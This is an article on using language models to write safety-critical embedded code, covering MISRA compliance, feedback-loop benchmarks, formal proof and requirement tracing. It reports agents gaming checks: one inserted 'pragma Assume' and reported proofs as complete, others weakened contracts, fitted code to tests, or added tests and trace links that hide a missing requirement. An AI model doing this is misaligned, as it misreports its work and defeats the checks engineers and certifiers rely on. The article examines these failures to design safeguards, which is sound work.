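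The MISRA consortium has long accepted machine-generated code. In the introduction to its guidelines on automatic code generation, MISRA (2025) notes that generators can produce undesirable constructs, and that "similar criteria can be applied" to their output as to handwritten code. The guidelines concern tools that translate Simulink and similar diagrams, and do not mention language models. They describe back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the diagram and the generated code on the same inputs and compare the results. This check would not work for code generated from an English prompt, because the prompt cannot be run.

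The latest edition of the C rules, MISRA C:2025, addresses AI-generated code, according to Parasoft, which sells static analysis tools. The company concludes that human oversight and robust testing remain essential.

### A cruise control written in a feedback loop

Umer completed a single turn of a feedback loop by showing ChatGPT the violation in its code and getting back a corrected line. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, automated the whole loop for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance from the vehicle in front. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, because carmakers' data protection requirements meant the model had to run locally.

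The model had to write a C++ function that takes the distance to the lead vehicle and the car's own motion, and returns throttle and brake commands. Each version went through four checks, which the researchers group together as "static", although the last one runs the code:

1. A structure check looks for the main function under the expected name and in the expected place.
2. The compiler has to accept the code.
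3. The static analyser Cppcheck looks for faults and breaches of MISRA rules.
4. Unit tests compare the function's outputs with the required ones.

After a failure, the model received an analysis of the error and tried again. When unit tests failed, the researchers withheld the details so that the model could not tailor its code to individual tests.

Code that passed all four checks then controlled a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator, together with other software that detected objects and steered. A monitoring program with access to the true positions compared the car's behaviour with the requirements. The lead vehicle moved at random, which again made it harder to fit the code to one scenario.

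Kirchner and Knoll ran the process three times from the beginning. On average, the model needed 16.3 attempts to pass the static checks: two for structure, two for compilation, 4.3 for Cppcheck and eight for the unit tests. In the simulator, all three functions followed the lead vehicle at roughly 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and none braked harder than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. Kirchner and Knoll do not report how many attempts the simulator stage took, so 16.3 is a minimum for the whole process.

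Three successes show that a small model can produce a working controller with enough feedback, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so. A process that failed 63 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

The requirements themselves raise doubts about these results. The researchers took their formula for the gap from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. The gap must be at least a fixed minimum or the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap, whichever is larger. With a time gap of one second, for example, 10 metres is enough up to 36 km/h, but a car at 108 km/h needs 30 metres. A steady 10-metre gap is therefore reassuring only at low speed. The braking limit did not apply in emergencies, but the functions stayed within it even then. This is comfortable for passengers, but it would be a fault if harder braking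 could have prevented a collision.

Repeated attempts also make the tests less reliable. Suppose a faulty version has a one in ten chance of passing an incomplete set of unit tests. If the model submits eight different faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is 57 per cent, even if the model learns nothing from the failures. A person who writes one version and fixes it thoughtfully gives the same tests fewer chances to miss a fault. Teams that use such loops therefore need a second set of tests that the loop never uses. The simulator partly served that purpose here.

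Loops like this one help weak models a good deal. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave models examples of earlier repairs and the results of a compiler, a static analyser and KLEE, a tool that explores many paths through a program. On 5,000 C tasks, the share of CodeLlama 7B's programs with security defects fell from 49 to 19 per cent. CodeLlama is an old model, and newer ones perform much better to begin with.

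### Newer models on embedded tasks

The best recent evidence comes from *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a virtual workbench for coding agents. It emulates four microcontrollers (small processors with built-in memory), 41 sensors and other components, and the circuits between them. The researchers gave eight models 598 tasks each and graded every program with hidden tests of what the emulated hardware did at set times. They repeated this with three levels of feedback.

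| What the agent could do | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compile | 79.9% |
| Compile, run the program and read its text output | 80.8% |
| Also change inputs, press buttons and inspect components | 89.1% |

At the first level, 99.7 per cent of the programs compiled, so compilation was almost useless for identifying which ones worked. Running them added little information. In one task, for example, the program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but the agent had set the wrong control bit, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is a plausible reading indoors, so the agent submitted the code. It found the mistake only when it could set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the reading was still zero.

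The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2 per cent of the tasks at the third level, far more than the 2025 experiments would suggest. However, it had also helped to build the tasks and their reference solutions, so the tasks may have suited the way it writes code.

To check the emulation, Zhao and colleagues ran 60 of the programs on physical boards. All 30 that had passed in emulation worked, and 29 of the 30 that had failed showed the same fault on the board as in emulation. The exception was a compass program that read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to its data sheet, the sensor freezes its output until the program has read all three, but the board carried a compatible copy that does not. The physical test therefore missed a fault that would have appeared with the original sensor.

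Judgement was still necessary when the agent had more feedback. In the 501 failed runs at the third level, the agent had nearly always tested its program with changing inputs. In 43 per cent of these runs, it overlooked a fault that was visible in its own results, and in another 35 per cent it tested only normal inputs and never the case that failed. People commonly make both mistakes, and independent reviewers are meant to catch them.

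The tasks include a keypad lock and a water-level display, and the grading does not cover MISRA rules or the evidence that a safety standard requires. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to industrial control. One of its five tasks is a pressure vessel whose controller must open the vent whenever the door is open and never run the compressor while the vent is open. All five tasks include a rule for when sensor readings stop arriving.

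When agents had to rely on their own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 14 of 15 runs, and Qwen3.5-27B, the best model that the researchers ran locally, passed in nine. Agents could easily accept a program before testing it enough. In the simplest task, a pump must start below a level of 30, stop above 80 and otherwise stay as it is. If an agent tests only 20 and 90, its program will pass those tests even if it wrongly switches the pump off at 50.

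Both of these benchmarks start from a complete description of a small device. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses code from larger projects, where a new function has to fit the existing code. The six models tested drew state machines reasonably well from written descriptions, but were clearly worse at turning the diagrams into code. This matters for safety work, because ten of the 12 developers interviewed for the study called state machines a core part of their job. The flight guidance modes in Cofer's example are a state machine.

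The models also struggled to move code between real-time operating systems, which schedule a device's tasks. The average pass rate for code moved from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread was only 17 per cent. Many failures came from functions that look alike in the two systems but handle their parameters or return values differently, so the translated code looked reasonable but misbehaved.

### What ordinary tests miss

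Worst-case execution time is the longest a piece of code can take for any permitted input and hardware state. Tests measure only the cases they run, so they can miss it. Suppose a generated function tries up to five times to read a wheel-speed sensor, waiting up to 2 milliseconds for a reply each time. With a working sensor, it finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. If a loose connector prevents any reply, it takes 10 milliseconds, and a brake controller that has to issue a command every 10 milliseconds issues it late.

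The cruise-control experiment included timing requirements, but the code ran on a 16-core desktop processor, so its speed there does not show how fast it would run on a car's controller. EmbedGym can check an output to within a tenth of a millisecond, which catches delays in the scenarios it runs but does not establish the longest possible delay. Engineers establish that with timing analysis, which examines every path through the program. Zinovyeva and colleagues point out that the redundant checks in generated code complicate this analysis.

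**Memory.** A function may need more memory for some inputs than for any in the tests. COBS adds up to one byte for every 254 bytes of data, but Öztop's test message had only 12 bytes. An encoder that omitted the extra byte for long messages would have passed, and in use it could write past the end of its buffer. Tests can also miss the greatest depth of the stack, which holds the local variables of all functions currently running. That depth depends on which functions call each other and when an interrupt arrives, and a test run may never produce the worst combination.

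**Interference between tasks.** Embedded programs usually run several tasks in turn, and an urgent task can interrupt another at almost any point. An 8-bit processor stores a 16-bit speed in two steps. If the speed rises from 255 to 256 and a second task reads it between the steps, it gets 0 or 511, depending on which half changed first. The steps may be a millionth of a second apart, so thousands of test runs can miss the fault, but it will occur regularly across a fleet of cars.

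Generated code may be prone to a related fault. The assistants in Öztop's study often kept counters and buffers in variables shared across the whole file. If two tasks call a function that uses these variables at the same time, each can overwrite the other's values. A benchmark that runs one function at a time will not reveal this. MISRA Rule 8.7 discourages some of these variables, so violations of it are among the more useful findings in the violation counts.

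Generated code can fit its tests without being correct. Öztop's prompt for CRC16 contained the test message, "123456789", whose correct checksum is 0xBB3D. A function that always returned 0xBB3D would have passed. Nobody reported a case this crude, but milder ones, such as a threshold adjusted until the last failing test passes, are hard to recognise.

This possibility also makes some of the gains from feedback hard to interpret. In one part of García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment, agents could resubmit after seeing detailed results from the hidden tests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed in four of 15 runs on its own and in ten with this feedback. Because the same tests decided whether it passed, the results don't show whether its controllers were better or just fitted the tests better.

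Withholding the details of failures, as Kirchner and Knoll did, reduces the risk. So do random inputs and a final set of tests that neither the model nor its operators have seen. Even with these measures, testing covers only a sample of the possible inputs. A formal proof covers every permitted input, provided that the specification is correct.

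## Checking generated code by mathematical proof

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most embedded projects because specialists had to write the specifications and guide the proving tool by hand. Coding agents can now do much of this work, and in November 2026 the toolmaker AdaCore was advertising a product that uses them this way.

### Contracts and proof obligations

A contract is a specification that engineers attach to a function. Its precondition must be true when other code calls the function, and its postcondition must be true when the function returns.

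```c
/*@ requires 0 <= max <= 1000;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  0 <= \result <= max;  */
int limit_brake(int request, int max);
```

This contract uses ACSL, a specification language for C. It belongs to a function that limits a brake command, on a scale where 1000 is full brake pressure. The `requires` line is the precondition: the highest pressure currently allowed, `max`, must lie between 0 and 1000. The `ensures` line is the postcondition: the result must lie between 0 and `max`. The `assigns` line forbids the function to change any variable outside itself. An assistant might write this body:

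```c
if (request > max) { return max; }
return request;
```

A prover such as the one in Frama-C, an open-source analysis platform for C, checks this code without running it. It works backwards from the postcondition along each path and produces proof obligations, which are logical statements that must hold for all values of the variables. On the path that returns `max`, the obligation is that `max` lies between 0 and `max`, which follows from the precondition. On the other path, `request` must lie between 0 and `max` whenever it is no larger than `max`. A program called a solver searches for values that break this statement and finds a request of −1, so the proof fails even though tests with requests of 0, 500 and 1200 would have passed.

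The assistant then revises the code:

```c
if ((request < 0) || (request > max)) { return 0; }
return request;
```

The prover accepts this version for every permitted combination of request and maximum, about 4.3 trillion of them with 32-bit integers. But if the driver brakes hard and the request is 1001 when the maximum is 1000, the function returns 0 and the car does not brake at all. Treating an out-of-range value as invalid is a sensible habit with sensor readings and a disastrous one here. The proof is correct, but the contract lacks a line:

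```c
ensures request > max ==> \result == max;
```

With this line, the prover rejects the function. The contract also needs a line for requests within the range, because without one, a function that returned 0 for all of them would still satisfy the contract. The contract is then about as long as the code, and whoever writes it can make the same mistakes. Proof is most useful when the property is much simpler than the code, for example when proving that 500 lines of braking logic never command more than the maximum.

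Loops need an invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass and after each pass. If a loop adds up ten readings between 0 and 1000, the invariant might be that the total after *i* passes lies between 0 and 1000 × *i*. The prover checks that each pass preserves the condition, and can then conclude that the final total is at most 10,000 and fits into a 16-bit number.

The prover also checks each call against the precondition. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) give the example of a procedure that replaces one character in a five-letter string. The prover accepts a call for position 2 and flags a call for position 10.

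### Trusting the checker instead of the author

A checker is sound if it never accepts code that breaks its specification. If a sound checker accepts a function, the function meets its specification, whether an engineer or a language model wrote it. Amilon and colleagues, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the truck maker Scania, apply this principle in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*. They trust the requirements, the specifications and the verification tools, but treat every implementation as untrusted, including those by human programmers.

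If the argument holds, engineers no longer need to worry that a vendor may change the model at any time, as those interviewed by Sun and Staron did. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German security company secunet that switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. Philipp saw no difference in quality and concluded that the prover mattered more than the particular model.

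Letting the model retry is also less dangerous with a prover than with an incomplete set of tests, because a sound prover rejects every version that breaks the contract, however many the model submits. But more attempts give the model more chances to produce code that, like the second brake function, meets the contract and is still wrong.

*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) describes a tool that asked GPT-3.5 for ten C programs at a time, checked them with Frama-C and returned the error messages to the model for up to ten rounds. It produced proved programs for nine of 15 small competition problems at the first try and for 13 after feedback. With the temperature at zero and one program per round, it solved only seven. Varied output, which is a nuisance elsewhere in safety work, probably helps when a prover selects the programs, although this comparison changed the number of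 programs as well as the temperature. The models are old and none of the problems needed a loop. *CASP* (2025), which presents a larger dataset for such research, notes how few code samples this and related work at Scania used.

Even a sound prover may run out of time on correct code, so a missing proof is not evidence of a fault.

### What AdaCore advertises and what it has shown

SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse, such as exceptions. Its prover is called GNATprove. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, dated 26 November 2026, AdaCore advertises GNAT Foundry as combining AI code synthesis, SPARK proof and requirements, and promises that it "proves every line".

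The strength of this promise depends on what is proved. At SPARK's Silver level, GNATprove shows that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflow or out-of-bounds array access. At Platinum, the highest level, it shows that the program meets a full functional specification. Both versions of the brake function would pass at Silver, even though one releases the brakes when the driver presses hardest.

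In AdaCore's workflow for a related task, translating C into Ada, the model writes and revises the code, and conventional tools decide whether it is acceptable. The model translates a file, the compiler reports errors and warnings, and the project's existing tests run. GNATprove then checks the code at Silver level, and the tests run again. The model may repeat each step several times before moving on. The existing tests matter because a Silver proof would not reveal that the translation computes something different from the original.

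Engineers include requirements in the proof by writing them as contracts. The chip maker NVIDIA, which uses SPARK for critical software, has published a process for doing this under ISO 26262. According to NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, GNATprove proves that a unit is consistent with its requirements if both are in SPARK. A machine can then recheck the link from requirement to code after every change. Translating an English sentence about braking into a SPARK contract still depends on a person's judgement.

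AdaCore's demonstrations had mixed results. The company reports that AI wrote and proved Platinum-level code for the cryptographic algorithms AES, SHA-256 and HMAC without human guidance. The model started from the US National Security Agency's specifications in Cryptol, a formal language for cryptography. In another demonstration, GitHub Copilot wrote a binary search from a finished contract, and the prover exposed faults in a couple of corner cases. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, an article in Embedded Computing Design, describes an agent that fixed the proofs in a SPARK memory library in about an hour with only a few hints. The library already contained specifications and assertions explaining why the proofs should work.

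The agents did best on code that already had a formal specification. Without one, they needed much more help. An AdaCore engineer asked an agent to bring existing SPARK code up to Silver and found that it took "the easy way out" when checks failed. The engineer worked with it on and off for a couple of weeks before much of the code passed, partly because the code's structure did not suit proof. Few brake or infusion pump projects start from a formal specification of that quality.

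All of these are the vendor's own demonstrations or use its code, and none involves a brake or flight controller. The best outside evidence is Philipp's, because secunet uses SPARK but does not make it. His agents wrote security software that runs without an operating system, including encryption, secure network connections and a messaging client. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations across 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of those obligations belong to a data structure that a person wrote.

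The strength of these proofs varied. They showed that the agents' code was functionally correct for three groups of basic algorithms and for the parts that read certificates and web messages. Philipp proved mainly the absence of run-time errors in the newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers and in all the network protocols.

A junior developer needed about six weeks to write FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant methods, and prove it free of run-time errors. With an agent, a comparable version took about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in labour but calls the single comparison illustrative. The supervisor wrote no code, contracts or proof steps, but did review the agents' specifications.

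### Lockheed Martin's requirements and Scania's trucks

Most embedded software is written in C, for which researchers have used other provers. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, left the existing code unchanged and had the model write the specifications. They used nine systems with 58 requirements in English, from a benchmark by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each requirement into assertions, which are conditions in the C code that must hold whenever the program reaches them. The verification tool ESBMC then checked the assertions.

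ESBMC is a bounded model checker. It unrolls the program for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to search for inputs that make an assertion fail. Any solution is a concrete example of the fault. If no solution exists, the check proves the program correct only up to that number of steps. For a controller that runs every 10 milliseconds, 100 steps cover one second, so the check would miss the overflow of a 16-bit counter that goes up by one each run, which happens after about 11 minutes. A technique called k-induction can extend the result to any number of steps by showing that *k* correct steps in a row are always followed by another correct step, as *ESBMC* explains.

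The combination reached a verdict on 27 of the 58 requirements (46.5 per cent), the same number as CoCoSim, an established NASA tool. Thirteen of the 27 came from one system that Wang and colleagues label as training cases for all the tools. Without that system, the figure is 14 of 45 (31 per cent). Most failures were timeouts. Even so, 46 of the 58 assertions (79 per cent) were logically equivalent to those that people had written for CoCoSim.

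ESBMC also found a fault that CoCoSim had missed. One function picks the middle of three sensor values by choosing the one nearest to their average. This always works in exact arithmetic. In the computer's arithmetic, if one value is about 10^24, rounding removes the difference between the other two, and the function may choose the smallest. CoCoSim could not detect the fault because it calculates with exact fractions. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the real program. One of the study's co-authors, Lucas Cordeiro, is ESBMC's lead developer, but the researchers confirmed the fault by running the code.

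The model misread two requirements and left out assumptions in two others. One omitted assumption was that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the NASA team had assumed but the document did not mention. People had made mistakes too. In one case, the NASA team had connected part of a check to the constant 0, so the check ignored inputs above 50.

Scania's researchers generate code from specifications. The truck modules they study run every 10 milliseconds and contain no unbounded loops or recursion, which makes them good candidates for proof. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) gave two OpenAI models the specifications of three modules, for a steering fluid warning, brake lights and backup power steering. Their tables show that, with one attempt and no feedback, at least one program for each module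 passed all its proof obligations, but their conclusion reports this for only two modules.

Five of the proved programs for backup steering fell into three groups, and a comparison tool could not show that the groups were equivalent to one another. Patil and colleagues conclude that the specification allowed more than one interpretation, although the tool can also fail on programs that behave alike but have different structures. One of their formal requirements, for example, is that the brake lights must be enabled in certain operating states if the supply voltage is not low. Taken alone, this requirement would allow a program that never turned the lights off.

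A follow-up paper, *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to ten models and four prompt styles. In 2026, Amilon and colleagues tried newer models on the steering fluid module and on a gearbox controller for electric trucks.

| Module | Author of the code | Result in Frama-C's prover |
|---|---|---|
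| Gearbox | Scania's engineers | Proved, 86 of 86 obligations |
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions | Proved |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Proved |
| Steering fluid | Scania's engineers | Proved, 80 of 80 obligations |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions | No result after 10 minutes |
| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | No result after 10 minutes |

A weaker model had written a fully proved steering fluid module in 2024. The 2026 module had to call the functions of the truck's shared database, but the researchers in 2024 had replaced that database with ordinary variables, which probably contributed to the earlier success.

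Writing the specifications and proving the existing code against them took about two weeks of an engineer's time per module. For the steering fluid module, 88 lines of C needed 271 lines of contracts, though a company could reuse some of these for other modules. The English requirements were so poor that Amilon and colleagues had to read the existing code to find out what they meant. Neither a team building a new module nor its coding assistant would have such code to consult.

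### When the model writes the specification too

Writing contracts now takes most of the effort, so researchers are using models to do it. *AutoACSL* (2026) describes a tool that prompts a model to write an ACSL contract from a C program and the results of static analysis. The tool then revises the contract until Frama-C can complete the proof or the tool stops without one. This method raised the rate of complete proofs by 24.7 to 51.7 per cent, depending on the model, compared with giving the model only the code.

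A contract that a model derives from code tends to describe what the code does. Suppose the valve controller should close the valve at 8 bar and above, but the code closes it only above 8. The model may well write "closed if the pressure is above 8" as the postcondition, and the prover will accept it. Such contracts help to find overflows and bad memory accesses, which are wrong whatever the program is for. But a proof can reveal the fault in the valve controller only if the contract comes from the requirement.

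*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) uses the term "intent-specification gap" for the difference between what the user wants and what the formal specification requires. A common automatic test checks whether a specification is well formed. An agent can cheat this test by writing the postcondition "true", which is well formed even though every function satisfies it.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model drafts Java code and established engineering tools check it through formal models that the developer never has to read. Wei and Zhu present the output as evidence relevant to safety standards and "a step toward certification". This lets developers without training in formal methods use proof, but someone independent still has to check that the formal models match the requirements.

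Using a model to write proofs is less of a problem than using one to write specifications, because a proof assistant can check every step of a proof, while specifications have no comparable check. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, by Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, describes using one model to write C from a user's specification and another to help construct the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that rejects the proof if the model makes a mistake.

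### What a correct proof can miss

Two defects in Philipp's project passed every GNATprove proof because no contract covered the properties they violated. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote a routine that always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the error. In SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote connections, the agent's code swapped two inputs when calculating the keys. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed when the other side was OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

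Independent tests found both errors, so code still needs testing after a proof. The tests have to come from a source other than the agent. Embedded teams rarely have a second implementation or official test values for their own brake controller, so they would need an engineer to write tests from the original requirement.

**Weakened checks.** An agent may also weaken the checks instead of fixing the code. When Philipp's agent could not complete some proofs, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which tells GNATprove to take a statement as true, and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. He could not ban exclusions, because code that interacts with the operating system needs them, so he relied on human review.

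An agent could do the same thing less visibly to the first brake function by adding `requires request >= 0` to its contract. The function would then pass with its code unchanged. Every caller would have to exclude negative requests, and if some callers are older C code that nobody has proved, no tool would check that they do. As with tests, a company can bar the agent from changing contracts that people have approved and send every new assumption or exclusion to a reviewer.

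**Behaviour between modules.** Amilon and colleagues found that a function can meet an ordinary ACSL contract and still make a forbidden call, because the call may not affect the properties in the contract. They wrote a separate checker with rules for each module, including a list of the functions the module may call. In their example of a faulty module, the program switches off the wrong warning signal. The checker does not yet verify the order of calls, such as whether a module sets up a warning before using it.

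A contract about results does not limit how long a function takes. The brake function could return the right value 50 milliseconds late and still meet its contract. To check deadlines, engineers still need the worst-case timing analysis they would do for handwritten code. Timing matters in encryption for a different reason: differences in execution time can reveal a secret key. Philipp had to add special measurement tools to look for these differences.

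The prover has to rely on engineers' specifications of how the hardware behaves. If the contract for a sensor driver specifies values between 0 and 1000 and the driver's body lies outside SPARK, GNATprove can use that range without examining the body. A broken sensor or a wrong register address can then produce values outside the range. The proof also applies to the source code, not to the machine code that runs on the device. The compiler in Philipp's project has not been proved correct, so a compiler bug could break a property that holds in the source. Tests on the real processor remain the main defence against both problems.

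### Qualifying the prover

A company that reduces testing or review because of a proof is relying on the prover instead of the coding assistant, so the prover needs to be qualified.

NVIDIA assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) to each of the Ada tools in its process. AdaCore supplies the qualification for ASIL D software for those at TCL2 and TCL3. A certificate for the GNATprove prover would provide little assurance if a project could change the tool's settings or ignore its assumptions. NVIDIA's *Requirements Concerning Tool Switches* lists options that engineers must or must not use when they run GNATprove, with a reason for each. NVIDIA also traces the assumptions on which GNATprove's results depend.

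Other provers are further from qualification. The developers of *ESBMC* still list compliance with safety standards among the tool's open challenges, although it has won 43 awards in verification and testing competitions. These competitions compare tools on a common set of programs, so they do not produce the project-specific evidence that qualification requires.

Provers are large programs and can have bugs. Philipp's set-up used four automatic solvers, and GNATprove normally accepts an obligation as soon as one of them proves it. The extra solvers allow GNATprove to prove more obligations, but they do not check one another's results, so an error in any of them could cause it to accept a false statement. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Isabelle reduce the amount of software that users must trust, because a small core program rechecks each step of a finished proof. Philipp's agents used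 Isabelle for the few obligations that the solvers could not prove.

A prover is a much more realistic candidate for qualification than a language model. Like a compiler, it has written rules that testers can use to derive test cases, including faulty programs that it must reject. A company can archive the version it has qualified and run it again years later. A proof might time out on a slower computer, but a timeout would not cause the prover to accept faulty code. If the prover stays fixed and people control the contracts, the company can replace the coding assistant without requalifying the prover.

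## Tracing generated code to its requirement and its origin

Tests and proofs show that code meets a specification, but an auditor also needs to know which requirement the code implements. The safety standards require this link for all code, whoever wrote it. With coding assistants, there is also the code's origin to trace, including the model, the prompt and the person who accepted the result. Neither record can replace the other, because a team may store every prompt and still ship a function that implements no requirement, or link a function correctly to its requirement without knowing that a model wrote it.

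### How an assistant can damage requirement links

Suppose requirement REQ-012 for the valve controller states that the controller shall command the valve closed whenever the measured pressure is 8,000 millibars (8 bar) or more. An assistant writes this function:

```c
bool valve_must_close(uint16_t pressure_mbar)
{
    if (pressure_mbar == 65535U) { return false; }   /* sensor fault */
    return (pressure_mbar >= 8000U);
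}
```

The comparison with 8,000 is correct, but nobody requested the line above it, which keeps the valve open when the sensor is broken. That line looks like sensible caution because some devices report a fault by sending 65,535, the largest 16-bit number.

Under DO-178C, engineers can find such additions by writing tests from the requirement, running them and measuring which parts of the code they execute. Tests at 7,999, 8,000 and 8,001 never reach `return false`, so the coverage report lists that statement as unexecuted.

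An assistant can hide a missing requirement by deriving tests from the code. For example, it can raise coverage to 100 per cent by adding a test that expects `false` for 65,535. If someone then asks it for the missing trace link, it can link the line to REQ-012 or draft a new requirement that the valve shall stay open after a sensor fault. Every line then has a test and a link, even though no engineer has decided that an open valve is safe when the sensor fails.

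*UserTrace* (2025) describes a tool for projects whose requirements are missing or incomplete. It generates requirements from the existing code and links the two. This can help engineers understand an old program, but such requirements, like contracts derived from code, are poor evidence that the program does what the customer wanted.

### A proposal from the space industry

European space projects follow the ECSS standards, one of which covers software product assurance, the work of checking that a project's software and processes meet their requirements. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a talk listed in the programme of ESA's *Software Product Assurance Conference 2025* (2025), considered how language models could fit into development under ECSS and DO-178C. Peter Seres, head of product development at the German company Astra Labs, also used the talk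 to promote the company's tool COMET, which monitors a project's engineering data for changes and uses AI models to check whatever a change affects.

Seres worries most about untracked AI-generated content. If engineers use a model for requirements, code, tests, documents or analyses and keep no record of it, nobody can later tell the model's work from a person's. Seres argues that a project can use an unqualified model properly only if it traces all AI-generated data and tracks whether somebody has reviewed each suggestion. Otherwise, the model would need qualification under DO-330, which he considers "currently not feasible for LLMs".

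Under DO-178C, a tool that automates a required check needs qualification unless somebody verifies its output. Tracking which artefacts a tool generated helps a company show that this verification took place, but does not replace it. Tracking may add little for source code if the team reviews and tests all code in the same way. It matters more for artefacts that are themselves checks. If an engineer asks an assistant to review the valve function against REQ-012 and files the answer as the review report, the assistant has automated a required check without anyone verifying its output, so it would need qualification. Nobody is likely to notice this unless the report is marked as generated.

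Seres also gives an example in which an engineer has a model generate a unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test converts a reading of 1,000, then gets the "expected" temperature by calling the same function again. It passes however wrong the conversion is. A trace matrix would still list it as a test of the requirement, so a reviewer has to check where the expected value came from.

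Under the proposed process, the project names the language model as a tool in its software product assurance plan. Engineers select and verify the project data that the model receives for each task. The project marks the model's output and records the review status of that output, and automated checks run again when related data change. Seres does not specify a format for the marks, a list of statuses or who may approve an artefact. He expects the continuous checks to offset the burden of the additional reviews but gives no figures, and his company sells such checks.

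Seres names 14 candidate activities for automation, including code generation, traceability analysis, test generation and the review of tests. A company that gave all four to one model would rely on that model to find its own misreadings. He recommends independent models trained and verified for specific uses. This is sensible, but two models provide less independence than two people because of the correlated errors described earlier.

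### Models draft and scripts count

A trace matrix is a table that links requirements to design elements, code and tests. Once every item has an identifier, an ordinary script can fill in the matrix and find its gaps. The V-Model Extension Pack, an open-source addition to Spec Kit (a toolkit for AI-assisted development from written specifications), leaves this part of the work to scripts.

A language model drafts requirements, designs and test procedures as text files. Engineers review the files and commit them to the version control system Git. Scripts then extract the identifiers and compare them. For example, the shared number "003" links requirement REQ-003 to its test case, ATP-003-A, and to that test case's scenario, SCN-003-A1. Between design levels, a separate field in the document, such as "Parent Requirements", records the link.

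The V-Model Extension Pack's page on acceptance tests, *Level 1*, describes a script that checks that every requirement has a test case, every test case belongs to an existing requirement, and every test case has at least one runnable scenario. The script returns 0 if all three hold and 1 if it finds a gap, so a build server can reject an incomplete change automatically.

The V-Model Extension Pack's *DO-178C Traceability* argues that only the scripts would need qualification, not the model, because a person reviews each of the model's drafts before anyone relies on it. This reasoning matches the standard's condition about verified output. The scripts fall under criterion 2 or 3 for verification tools, and the project supplies 711 tests for them. A company would still have to show that the scripts do what its own project needs, but that is realistic for a few text-matching programs.

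A complete matrix can still be wrong. In the documentation's example, a model writes 250 milliseconds in a requirement instead of 150. The design and the tests then repeat the wrong limit, every identifier matches, and the script reports full coverage. The documentation calls the model, the human reviewer and the script "three independent checks", but only the reviewer can catch the wrong number, because the script checks only the structure and the model can't independently check its own mistake.

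The naming scheme has a similar weakness. A test called ATP-003-A counts as a test of REQ-003 whatever it tests. The validators read the project's documents, not its C code, so they would miss the extra line in the valve function. The pack imports results from a separate coverage tool, and those results could reveal the line if the tests were based on the requirement.

### How accurately models recover missing links

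A team that has accepted generated code without recording links may ask a model to reconstruct them. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, measured how well this works with GPT-5 on three public Java projects. The relevant measures are recall, the share of the true links that the model finds, and precision, the share of its proposed links that are true.

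The established method first retrieves the 20 code files whose text most resembles the requirement, then asks the model about each one. It cannot link the requirement to any file outside those 20. In one tourism program, a use case about visitor feedback involves six files, but the method found only the two whose vocabulary resembled the use case. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave the model all the code at once. They also tried a debate in which one agent argues for links, another argues against them and a third decides.

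The results for Dronology, an aerospace project with 57 requirements and 184 code files, show the trade-off. People had identified 393 of the 10,488 possible requirement-file pairs as true links.

| Method | True links found | True links missed | Wrong links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 20 files, then classify | 95 | 298 | 111 |
| All code, cautious prompt | 101 | 292 | 126 |
| All code, prompt that favours completeness | 274 | 119 | 1,225 |
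| Debate, prompt that favours completeness | 198 | 195 | 554 |

Across the three projects, the most complete method had a recall of 80.9 per cent and a precision of 17.8 per cent. An engineer would have to reject more than four proposed links for each true one, and about a fifth of the true links would still be missing. Debate raised precision to 24.5 per cent and lowered recall to 71.0 per cent.

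These results also qualify Seres's advice to select the model's input carefully. With the same cautious prompt, giving GPT-5 all the code raised average recall from 42.3 to 50.4 per cent with almost no loss of precision. Automatic selection by similar wording had removed relevant files. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

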